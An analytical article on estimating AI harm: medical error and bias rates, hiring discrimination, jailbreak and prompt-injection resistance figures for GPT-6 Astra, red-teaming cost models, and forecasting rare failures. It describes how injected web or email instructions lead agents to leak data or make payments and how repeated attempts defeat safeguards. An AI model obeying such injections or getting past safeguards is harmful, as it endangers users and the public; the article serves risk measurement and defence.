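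Comparing two models on the same hard set is safer, but the set can still favour one of them. Suppose two models each get 2% of all questions wrong, but on different questions. If a tester gives both models only the questions the first got wrong, the first will do terribly and the second will look almost perfect. A set made from the failures of earlier models favours a new model in the same way. OpenAI's relative improvements could therefore be larger on these sets than in ordinary use.

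The warning also doesn't show that the everyday rate is low, because users can flag only the errors they notice. Someone who believes a wrong dose has no reason to report it, so the set probably misses many of the errors that do the most damage.

Hard tests and live use can give conflicting results. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.901 on simulated conversations about self-harm, a statistically significant drop from the previous ChatGPT model's 0.967. But when OpenAI tried the new model on live users, it saw no increase in undesirable responses, and it planned to investigate the difference. OpenAI had also measured live traffic for GPT-5, and early trials showed that flattery fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. It could presumably publish an everyday hallucination rate for its newest models in the same way.

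Scores on health benchmarks don't measure error rates. Astra scored 64.7 out of 100 on HealthBench Professional, a test based on clinicians' use of chatbots, up from 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model earns points for meeting the criteria in a marking scheme, and OpenAI then adjusts the score for length because longer answers have more chances to earn points. An answer could lose points for leaving out something useful, so Astra's score doesn't mean that 35.3% of its answers are wrong.

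### From wrong answers to injured people

The rest of the calculation needs invented numbers. Suppose that people ask a chatbot 10 million medical questions a day, that 2% of its answers are seriously wrong, that 5% of the people who get a wrong answer act on it, and that 1% of those come to harm:

10,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 100 people a day

The last two percentages together give the chance that a failure leads to harm, and OpenAI's hallucination tests measure neither. For example, a grader can identify a wrong dose but can't observe whether anyone took it.

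The next table changes one or two of the invented numbers at a time.

| Answers seriously wrong | People who act on them | Of those, people harmed | People harmed per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 5% | 1% | 100 |
| 0.8% | 5% | 1% | 40 |
| 2% | 1% | 0.1% | 2 |
| 2% | 20% | 5% | 2,000 |

The second row shows that cutting the error rate by 60%, about the improvement OpenAI reported in August, saves 60 people a day. The last two rows keep the error rate unchanged but use different guesses about how people behave, none of them absurd, and the result varies by a factor of 1,000. Measuring the error rate more precisely would hardly narrow this range.

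The factors may also depend on each other. As a chatbot becomes more accurate, people may stop checking its answers. If the error rate fell to 0.8% while the share of people acting on wrong answers rose from 5% to 12.5%, the chatbot would still harm 100 people a day. The kind of error that remains also matters, because people ignore absurd advice. A model that makes fewer absurd mistakes but just as many plausible ones will improve its score without making anyone safer.

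*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,298 participants were given descriptions of medical situations and asked what the condition might be and what kind of care to seek. Some participants used one of three language models, including GPT-4o, and a control group used any source they liked. By themselves, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right kind of care in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group on either measure.

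Nearly all of the models' advantage therefore disappeared when people used them, so a high benchmark score may not mean that users benefit. Errors are also less certain to lead to harm, because people who fail to take in good advice may also fail to take in bad advice. The study provides little evidence about the last factor, since the situations were made up and nobody was ill. The models are also old now. Estimating how many people come to harm would require following real users over time or finding cases in medical records.

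### Why bias needs a comparison

A single answer rarely reveals bias, because it may have nothing wrong with it. A tester has to change one characteristic, such as the person's sex, keep everything else the same and compare many results.

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), by Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI, did this with users' names. ChatGPT can remember a name from one conversation to the next, and a name often suggests a person's sex or ethnic background. In one example, a user asks for simple projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT generally suggests projects for one or the other. Both are reasonable answers, but the proportion of each changed when the researchers changed the user's name.

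Eloundou and colleagues studied whether chatbots treat their users fairly, since people may use chatbots more to write their own CVs than to screen other people's. Most earlier work had studied what they call third-person fairness, such as fairness to applicants assessed by a model. Another language model compared the answers given to different names, and human raters checked a sample of its judgements. Users with female-sounding names got friendlier and simpler language slightly more often. OpenAI put the rate of harmful stereotypes at about one in 1,000 answers overall and up to about one in 100 for some tasks on older models. It has since replaced all the models in the study.

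Even an average of one in 1,000 can matter, because bias accumulates in a way that hallucinations don't. Someone whose name makes the answers slightly simpler may get such answers for years. The user couldn't report any one of them as a harm, and only someone who has the answers given to other people can see the difference.

OpenAI also tested GPT-5 on BBQ, a set of questions written to expose stereotypes. Some questions don't contain enough information to answer. For instance, a passage might mention an old man and a young man and ask which is forgetful, and the right response is that nobody can tell. Others include the answer, to test whether a stereotype overrides it. GPT-5 thinking scored about the same as o3 on the first kind and slightly lower on the second. By August 2026, the card for GPT-5.6 had a section on hallucinations but none on bias.

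### Measuring political bias

For political bias, testers change the slant of the question. In OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the company describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics, mainly from American politics. Each topic has five versions, which run from an emotionally charged liberal question through a neutral one to an emotionally charged conservative one. GPT-5 thinking grades each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased), looking for five things:

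- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's view
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than the other
- refusing to discuss the subject without good reason

The models did well on neutral and slightly slanted questions and showed moderate bias on charged ones. Strongly charged liberal questions reduced their objectivity more than charged conservative ones. OpenAI reports worst-case scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and says the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier ones. Even OpenAI's reference answers did not score zero. These scores aren't failure rates. A score of 0.138 doesn't mean that 13.8% of answers were biased, so multiplying it by the number of political questions doesn't give the number of biased answers.

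OpenAI applied the same grader to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all answers show signs of political bias. It attributes this partly to how rarely people ask politically slanted questions. The rate would be higher if only answers about politics were counted. To illustrate with invented figures, if one answer in 100 concerned politics, 0.01% of all answers would be 1% of the political ones. If ChatGPT gave a billion answers a day, up to 100,000 of them could be biased.

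A Stanford study by Andrew Hall and two co-authors was less favourable to chatbots than OpenAI's estimate. Both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in how popular models discussed contentious topics (Harrison, 2025). The findings can both be correct, since the Stanford participants saw only contentious topics and OpenAI's estimate covers everything people ask. But perceived slant isn't proof of bias. Using a GPT-5 model to judge GPT-5 models isn't ideal either, because a grader that shares a model's slant would have trouble detecting it.

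Anthropic has also used a comparison for each of its models since February 2025. Its "paired prompts" test checks whether a model handles requests on the same subject differently when they come from opposing political viewpoints. The test has the advantage that nobody has to decide what a perfectly neutral answer looks like, but it would miss a slant that affected both answers equally.

### Bias in hiring

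Hiring makes it easier to turn a difference between groups into a count of people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool invites 30% of the applicants in one group to an interview and 24% of equally qualified applicants in another. The ratio is

24% ÷ 30% = 0.8

If 100,000 people from the second group apply, the tool invites 24,000 of them, 6,000 fewer than the 30,000 it would invite at the first group's rate. If 500 apply, it invites 30 fewer. The ratio between the two groups' invitation rates is 0.8 in both cases, so it measures how unfair the tool is but not how much harm it does.

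In 1978, US federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The hypothetical tool's ratio is exactly 0.8, so it would pass despite the 6,000 missing invitations.

Real applicants differ in experience and education, so a gap in selection rates could have causes other than bias. To address this, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) assigned social identities to about 361,000 résumés at random in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*. They asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to score the résumés for entry-level jobs. With similar experience, education and skills, women got higher scores than men, and Black men got lower scores. They estimate that these differences could change the chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points if an employer used a score cut-off to choose applicants.

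The study needed many résumés because the differences are small. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap), detecting a gap between 30% and 24% takes roughly 850 applicants per group, and detecting one between 30% and 29% takes about 33,000. An employer with a few hundred applicants a year would not notice a one-point bias in its own records.

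In the invented case, a gap of one to three points would mean 1,000 to 3,000 fewer people chosen out of 100,000, and a ratio between 0.9 and 0.97, well above the 0.8 rule's threshold. As with medical answers, the estimate still lacks the step from selection to harm. Some of those people would have turned the job down or found an equally good one, and others would have been out of work for months. If the number of jobs is fixed, somebody else gets each one, so the loss to one group is partly a gain to another. Adding up lost wages would therefore overstate the total economic damage, though the outcome is still unjust.

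### Compared with what?

Even a low error rate can harm many people when a system is widely used. A doctor who gives seriously wrong advice to 2% of patients affects a few dozen people a year, while the hypothetical chatbot gives such advice to 200,000 people a day. Of those, 100 come to harm each day, or 36,500 a year.

Defenders of these systems reply that people would otherwise have asked someone or something else and also got wrong answers. Suppose that the people in the example would have got seriously wrong answers 3% of the time from friends, forums and search engines, and would have acted on them just as often. Then 150 people a day would have been harmed without the chatbot, so it prevents 50 injuries a day. The difference between the harms with and without the chatbot is the right number to use when deciding whether to release a model, and a raw count of harms is misleading.

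But the comparison needs evidence, which developers seldom provide. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, people who used whatever sources they liked did no worse than those who used a language model, so the chatbot cannot be assumed to be better. The comparison also depends on what people would have done without the chatbot. Asking it may be better than asking a friend, but may not be better than calling a doctor. For people who would not have asked anyone, every wrong answer they act on is a new harm.

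There are good figures for human bias in hiring. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to large American companies and found that distinctively Black names reduced the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. This is within the range that An and colleagues estimated for language models. The two studies measured different things, so they don't show that human and model bias are equal, but they also don't support the idea that replacing recruiters with a model would remove the bias or make it dramatically worse.

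Even when the error rates are equal, a widely used model can repeat the same mistake wherever it is used. Different recruiters have different prejudices, so someone rejected unfairly by one company may do well at the next. If many companies use the same model, it may reject the same person everywhere. The average rate of unfair rejection would be no higher, but fewer people would bear far more of it. Similarly, a model that has a drug's dose wrong may give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks about it.

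The other reply is that an average doesn't show severity. In the invented medical example, 100 people a day could mean 100 upset stomachs, or 99 upset stomachs and a death. OpenAI's older measure helped a little because it counted answers with a *major* error. The August 2026 card counts answers with any factual error, and the Astra card also counts any error, so a wrong publication date and a wrong dose now count the same. The August card's separate set of medical, legal and financial questions partly makes up for this, though a question on a serious subject can still produce a trivial mistake.

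This reply is a reason to report how errors are distributed by severity and by the people they affect, alongside the average. It doesn't show that the harm is smaller, and the harm could just as easily be larger if the remaining errors are the serious ones. In the hiring study, for example, the models scored women higher and Black men lower, so a test that compared all Black applicants with all white ones would have mixed the two effects and might have found almost no gap.

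## Jailbreaks: OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra and the chance that safeguards fail

A wrong dose or an unfair hiring score can happen without anybody wanting it. Misuse starts with someone who wants to cause harm, so its expected harm has different factors:

expected harm = people who try × chance that they get past the safeguards × rise in their chance of success × severity

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 people a year try to use a model for a serious attack. One in ten gets past the safeguards, the model's help raises each one's chance of success by one percentage point, and a successful attack costs €100 million:

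50 × 0.10 × 0.01 × €100 million = €5 million a year

A jailbreak test helps estimate only the second factor, the chance that an attempt gets past the safeguards. Halving that chance halves the expected harm. But if 500 people try instead of 50, the expected harm is ten times as large, even though the test results are the same.

Multiplying the figures this way also assumes that the people who get past the safeguards are typical of those who try. Skilled people are probably better at both jailbreaks and attacks. Suppose the five who get through are the most skilled, and the model raises their chance of a successful attack by 5.5 percentage points but everyone else's by only 0.5. The average rise across all 50 people is still one point, but the expected harm is €27.5 million.

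### Testing Astra without its filters

GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, is the first model that OpenAI has rated Critical for cyber capability. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Jailbreaking Astra could therefore do more damage than jailbreaking an earlier OpenAI model.

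In the first of two jailbreak tests, OpenAI gave Astra a fixed set of adversarial prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity and recorded the share it refused, with a 95% confidence interval. Attacker models, which are language models that OpenAI uses to jailbreak other models, had written the prompts for use against earlier GPT models. Half came from an attacker that OpenAI had held out of Astra's training, which helps to show whether Astra learned to resist jailbreaks in general or only the kinds it had trained on.

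According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of attacks that succeeded therefore fell almost fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%.

As with the hallucination tests, a test set built around older models' failures probably exaggerates the new model's improvement. The held-out attacker solves only part of this problem because its prompts, though new to Astra, targeted Astra's predecessors. An attacker that spent the same effort on Astra itself would presumably succeed more often.

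The confidence intervals don't account for attacks that nobody tried. Assuming 1,000 prompts, the interval around 91.5% would run from about 89.8% to 93.2%. That range reflects chance variation in which prompts were included.

OpenAI's second test is closer to what a determined person would do. The attackers read Astra's answers and change their approach over several turns. A grader then judges whether any answer could meaningfully help with the harmful request. OpenAI reports the worst case for each attack budget, the number of attempts an attacker gets. With a budget of 50, Astra passes only if it gives no unsafe help in all 50 attempts. Astra did better than earlier models, which OpenAI considers promising because the attackers were quite different from those used in training.

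OpenAI ran both tests on the model alone, without the filters it uses in the product, so the 8.5% is not the chance that an attacker gets past all of Astra's safeguards. If a filter missed one in ten attacks and its mistakes were independent of the model's, the combined rate would be 0.85%. If the filter missed every attack that fooled the model, the rate would still be 8.5%. OpenAI tries to avoid this in biology by training the model's refusals separately from the filters, but the same wording could disguise a request from both.

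### Why the number of attempts matters

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the standard formula for repeated attempts. If each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, then

P(at least one success in n attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who tries 90 times has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once. Repeating the same attack raises the chance that it will eventually work, so a success rate means little without the number of attempts.

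OpenAI's results on prompt injection enter the risk estimate differently from its results on jailbreaks. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get forbidden help, whereas in an indirect prompt injection, somebody else puts instructions into a web page, email or document, and an AI agent working for an innocent user reads them. The agent might then send the user's data to a stranger or make a payment. The attacker doesn't need the model's expertise, so the estimate leaves out the factor for uplift. It depends instead on how often agents come across such instructions, how often they obey them and what damage follows.

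Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injection attempts in OpenAI's internal test, up from 96.23%. (OpenAI also reports 99.99% on what it calls direct injection, where users themselves try to override the instructions of OpenAI or a developer.) Applying the formula to the two indirect results gives the following chances of at least one success:

| Resistance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
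| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 96.23% | 3.8% | 32% | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| 99.79% | 0.21% | 2.1% | 19% | 88% |

An attacker now needs about 330 attempts for an even chance of success, up from about 18, which is a large improvement. But 330 attempts may not be much of an obstacle for someone who can automate them, and the 88% chance of success after 1,000 attempts is much less reassuring than the 99.79% figure.

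The 88% depends on the attempts being independent, which they aren't. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems under attack, ran 1,810 selected injection attacks on a version of Astra with its safeguards on. It estimated an 8.5% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts per scenario, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. (The 8.5% matches the cyber jailbreak figure by coincidence.)

Two very different explanations would fit Gray Swan's figure. Every scenario might be equally weak, with a 0.59% chance of success per attempt, in which case 1,000 attempts on a scenario would succeed at least once 99.7% of the time. Or 8.5% of the scenarios might have a weakness that attackers find within 15 attempts, while the others have none, in which case 1,000 attempts would still succeed in only 8.5% of scenarios. Gray Swan's estimates for one and ten attempts help to distinguish the two. If the success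 rate hardly rises between one attempt and 15, a few weak scenarios probably account for most of the successes.

When weaknesses cluster like this, the formula overstates the danger. OpenAI can also act between attempts. It may restrict or ban an account after repeated suspicious requests, and according to its *Safety overview* (2026), it can make Astra refuse more requests from users it flags as potentially high risk.

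Touzet and colleagues warn that the formula can also understate the danger, because attackers learn from failed attempts. A successful attempt may also work for other people. It seems safer to expect a single patient attacker's chance of success to grow faster than the formula predicts, at least until the developer notices. The chance probably grows much more slowly when many unskilled people copy the same old prompt.

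Repeating a harmful request can produce a harmful answer without a jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests, unaltered, to Llama 2, a small open model from 2023. When they sent each request once, none of their three automated judges counted any answer as harmful. When they sent each request 100 times at an ordinary setting, the judge that seems strictest, a language model following a written scoring guide, found a harmful answer to half the requests.

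Part of that result could be judging error, since some of the answers were incoherent or unrelated. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe answers has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 safe answers. Still, one refusal is weak evidence that the model will refuse again, because a prompt can lead to a range of answers and a test usually samples one. Zhou and Wang (2026) make the same point with more detailed measurements in *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*. They found prompts for which the most likely opening of an answer led to no harmful answers in their samples, while other likely openings often led to harmful ones.

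### What counts as a successful attack?

Nguyen and colleagues compared eight kinds of attack on three small open models, and the results depended heavily on the choice of judge. A judge that looks only for phrases typical of a refusal counted one kind of attack as successful in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%), the highest rate of the eight. A language model using a scoring guide counted four successes (2.7%) for the same attack, the lowest rate.

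Nguyen and colleagues checked one model's final answers and found that 31 of 50 merely restated the request, without refusing or helping. Anyone estimating the risk of misuse would prefer the second judge in this case. Nguyen and colleagues don't claim that it is accurate in general, because they had no independent human labels to check it against. Across all attacks and models, the average success rate was 68.3% under the phrase-matching judge, 20.0% under a trained classifier and 26.8% under the language model.

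The ranking of attacks also changed with the number of answers each could collect. On one model, an attack allowed up to 25 answers beat an attack allowed only one by 32 percentage points. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed both up to five answers, the first attack trailed by 50 points. They had also changed how the first attack searched, so the answer limit may not explain the whole reversal.

A larger benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, is meant to fix some of these choices in advance. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight systems, whose developers publish the trained models for anyone to run. They used 264 prompts, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm, first in plain form and then with jailbreak attacks applied. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. Maple and colleagues call this difference of 7.57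 percentage points the resilience gap.

The average gap combines very different results. The three smaller systems had a mean gap of about 21 points. If every system counts equally in the average, the five larger ones must have averaged about zero, and three of those gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues suggest that these systems may be robust, may have failed to understand the altered prompts, or may have reacted to the form of an attack regardless of its content. Errors by the judges could also explain the results.

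The benchmark's automated judges tended to mark safe answers as unsafe, which inflates the measured rates both with and without an attack. To use invented figures, if the judges wrongly flagged 5% of safe answers and caught every unsafe one, the true rates would be about 6.4% without an attack and 14.4% with one. The gap would hardly change, but attacks would more than double the share of unsafe answers instead of raising it by two thirds.

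Severity is harder to estimate because the benchmark has the same number of prompts for each of its 11 kinds of harm, which include defamation and intellectual property as well as indiscriminate weapons. A system could improve its average by refusing more requests for defamation while becoming more helpful to someone building a weapon. Violent crimes and indiscriminate weapons showed the largest increases under attack, so a misuse estimate needs those results separately. It would also need other tests, because the benchmark covers single text prompts and leaves out long conversations and agents.

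The choice of prompts matters just as much for Astra. On OpenAI's test of severe biology requests, the model without added safeguards scored 0.998 for safety. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested Astra with safeguards and found that it refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two results probably differ because SecureBio and OpenAI chose different requests and used different standards for what counts as unsafe, so comparing them directly would wrongly suggest that safeguards made Astra less safe. SecureBio also noted that the answers a model does give can vary considerably in risk.

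A model that refused every request would get a perfect jailbreak score but be useless, so it also matters how often a model refuses harmless ones. In SecureBio's test, Astra allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What does red-teaming effort prove?

Since almost any safeguard fails eventually, some testers measure how much an attacker would have to spend to break it. In July 2026, FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The costs differed more than a hundredfold between models. For GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak (one that works on many different forbidden requests) below an estimated $14,000.

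This is the same GPT-5.6 Sol that refused only 59% of OpenAI's cyber jailbreaks. The two results are compatible because OpenAI switched off the product's filters and counted individual requests, while FAR.AI looked for a method that would work reliably. FAR.AI's measure is more useful for the second factor in the misuse chain because an analyst can ask how many would-be attackers have $14,000 and would spend it this way.

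But only the person who finds the jailbreak bears the cost. If that person shares the jailbreak with 49 others, the cost averages $280 per person. OpenAI's red-teaming of Astra also concentrated on reusable attacks, which can be used in many attempts at misuse once someone discovers them.

One part of OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a standard AI chip), counting only the computing for Astra's answers. The attackers could see Astra's reasoning and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies, which made their job easier than an outsider's. They found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. OpenAI didn't publish the number of jailbreaks found or the hours for the rest of the search, so outsiders can't calculate the effort per jailbreak.

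Four private red-teaming organisations also tested Astra's safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. To qualify, an attack first had to obtain help that OpenAI's policies forbid. OpenAI then checked how much ability the model lost under the attack, because a jailbreak can make a model worse at the task. This is a sensible way to connect the second factor with the third, since an attacker gains little if the model helps but does the work badly.

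If testers find no jailbreak, their effort sets only a lower limit on how much effort a jailbreak takes, and only for attackers like them. Clymer and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, explain how a developer could use measurements of effort to estimate risk. Their example is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. A hypothetical developer asks red-teamers to evade its safeguards and measures the effort they need. It then puts that figure into an "uplift model", which estimates how many people the extra effort would deter and how much risk remains.

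Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. Each year 100 people consider an attack that would take ten weeks with an unprotected model, and 40 of them would persist that long. Red-teamers find that blocked answers and banned accounts add 20 weeks. If only eight people would persist for all 30 weeks, the safeguards reduce the number of serious attempts by 80%.

Then somebody publishes a jailbreak that cuts the extra time from 20 weeks to two. If 35 people would persist for 12 weeks, the reduction falls from 80% to 12.5% until the developer fixes the problem. Clymer and colleagues therefore want the developer to keep updating its estimate after release, so that it can respond quickly to a new jailbreak.

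This approach makes red-teaming results much more useful. Its weakest input is how long a would-be attacker persists before giving up, which red-teaming doesn't measure and nobody has good data on. If 20 people would persist for 30 weeks instead of eight, the safeguards cut serious attempts by only half. Professional red-teamers may also work faster than a novice or slower than a well-funded state, so their effort needs adjusting for each kind of attacker. Writing the model down lets critics see these guesses and argue about them.

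### How much does the model's help add?

Someone who gets past every safeguard may still gain little help from the model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a laboratory test of this. The study randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with language models or with the internet alone on a series of tasks that together simulated the process of producing a virus.

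Of the participants with models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. That is about four people against five, a difference easily explained by chance. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so models could have lowered the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

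If the invented attackers had a 1% chance of success without the model, the model would add 0.4 percentage points at the central estimate, bringing the expected harm to €2 million a year. At the top of the interval, it would add 1.62 points, bringing the expected harm to €8.1 million a year. At the bottom, it would make attacks less likely to succeed. These figures assume that an increase on single tasks applies to a whole attack, which the trial doesn't show.

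The result is evidence that novices using the models of mid-2025 posed a smaller risk of biological misuse than benchmark scores suggest. Those models already did well on biology tests, but the people using them gained little, much like the participants in the medical experiment by Bean and colleagues. The trial provides weaker evidence about people with laboratory training, who might make better use of good advice.

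The trial result is also weaker evidence about newer models. Astra got the highest scores SecureBio had seen on two of its tests of biological knowledge, and no comparable laboratory trial of a 2026 model seems to exist. Benchmarks have been poor predictors of what people achieve, which is a reason to run another trial rather than assume that the old result still holds.

A successful jailbreak could provide far more uplift for cyberattacks than for laboratory work, because a model can do much of a cyberattack itself. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra took 29 hours to break into a browser that lacked some of its usual protections, and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official version. Human experts supervised but gave it no ideas. A person with that kind of help wouldn't need the hands-on skills that the novices in the laboratory lacked.

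### A gap that no jailbreak test would find

Jailbreak tests assume that the safeguards are switched on, but some of Anthropic's were off for almost a year. The company disclosed this in a risk report in August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on that document, gives the main figures.

From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block dangerous biological content did not cover outside contractors who provide human feedback on Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access, and only the contracting firms had vetted them. They had about 133 million exchanges with the models. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the record of what they would have flagged, so Anthropic's reviewers saw no warnings.

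Anthropic later used another model to search the transcripts it had kept. Excluding red-teaming, the search flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. Anthropic also argues that serious help with a biological weapon would take repeated exchanges over weeks. This is reassuring about what happened, but less so about the potential for misuse, because the contractors averaged about 2,660 exchanges each and many therefore had enough time and access for a long project.

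A small gap can outweigh a very good test result. Suppose that safeguards stop 99.9% of would-be attackers on the public product, but 1% of attackers have access to a channel without filters, where half of them succeed. The overall chance of getting past the safeguards is then

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 0.6%

This is six times the tested rate of 0.1%, and nearly all of it comes from the untested channel, so further work on jailbreaks would hardly reduce it.

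Stolen access has a similar effect. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get a key to several Anthropic models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

The commentary also reports that Anthropic revised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons because of the gap in the filters. The new rating was no higher than "low". Anthropic had based the earlier rating partly on protections that a large group of users didn't have. To catch this kind of error, a developer has to check which users and products its safeguards cover. It also has to keep records of that coverage separate from the safeguards, so that one setting can't disable both.

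## Predicting rare failures from small test sets

Developers test a model on hundreds or thousands of prompts, and after release people send it billions. A failure that happens once in a million answers will almost certainly not appear in a test of 1,000 prompts, but it will happen about 1,000 times in a billion answers. Several research groups have developed ways to estimate failure rates too low to observe in an ordinary test. These methods estimate only one of the four factors in expected harm, the failure rate.

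### What a clean test proves

A model that passes 1,000 tests without a failure may still fail sometimes. If its true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of 1,000 passes in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. A tester can ask how high p would have to be for such a clean run to have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives −1,000p ≈ −3, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, and ln 0.05 is about −3. So p is about 3/1,000, or 0.3%. In general, after n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

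A failure rate of 0.3% would produce 300,000 failures over 100 million queries. The true number could be zero, but the test can't rule out 300,000. To lower the bound to one expected failure in 100 million queries, the tester would need about 300 million tests with no failures.

The bound also assumes that the test prompts are a random sample of what people will ask. If they are harder than ordinary queries, as in OpenAI's recent hallucination tests, the failure rate in everyday use is probably lower. The bound is a poor guide to real use if the test leaves out difficult cases.

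### Measuring how close a query comes to failing

A tester who asks each query once learns only whether that answer was acceptable. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query with an elicitation probability of 1% passes 99 single tests out of 100 on average, but is much more worrying than a query with a probability of one in a billion.

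At scale, a few of the worst queries often account for most of the risk. In a set of a million queries, for example, ten might have an elicitation probability of 10% and the rest one in a billion. The ten bad queries would produce one expected failure, and the other 999,990 would produce about 0.001. A developer therefore learns very little about the risk from the average query. The risk depends mainly on how bad the worst queries are, and a larger set will usually contain worse ones.

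Extreme-value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers use to study floods and storms, describes how the largest values in a sample behave. For many distributions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three known shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape. In its tail, the share of cases above a given level falls by a constant factor each time the level rises by a fixed amount, so the logarithm of that share is nearly a straight line. They explain intuitively why elicitation probabilities should behave this way, but they don't prove it.

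Probabilities can't exceed 1, which would bend the line, so they first convert each elicitation probability p into a score with no upper limit:

score = −ln(−ln p)

For the highest scores, they then assume that

ln(share of queries above the score) = a × score + b

and choose a and b to fit the ten highest scores in the test set. Among n queries after release, the highest score should be close to the level that one query in n exceeds. Setting the share to 1/n gives the forecast:

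highest score among n queries ≈ −(ln n + b) ÷ a

Converting that score back gives an elicitation probability.

In this invented example, the line is drawn through two points instead of ten. In a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million (10⁻⁶), and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). This gives a ≈ −5.68 and b ≈ −19.5. The size of the exponent falls by a third between these points, from 6 to 4, and on a straight line it falls by a third of its current value with every further tenfold increase in queries.

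| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.0001% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.22% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | Forecast |

If the tester had asked each of the 1,000 queries once, the model would very probably have passed every time. The forecast is that, among a million queries, one will make the model fail about once in 15 attempts.

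The forecast is sensitive to small changes in the data. If the second measurement had been 0.02% instead of 0.01%, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 3.9% instead of 1.7%. Fitting ten points reduces this sensitivity, but ten is still few, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts depend on which queries happen to be in the test set.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

For misuse, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured elicitation probabilities on two Claude models and their base versions. They then used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000 other queries, and compared the forecasts with the measured values. For one type of forecast, they reused queries to simulate up to 500,000 queries.

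The paper compares its method with a simpler one, the log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores. The bell curve depends mostly on ordinary queries, so the comparison shows whether focusing on the extremes helps.

| What they forecast | Average error, Gumbel method | Average error, log-normal baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest elicitation probability after release | 1.7 | 2.4 |
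| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The errors are in orders of magnitude, so an average of 1.7 means that a typical forecast was off by a factor of about 50. But the errors varied widely. For the highest elicitation probability, 72% of the Gumbel forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. If the average covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. But the method tended to err on the safe side. Its forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

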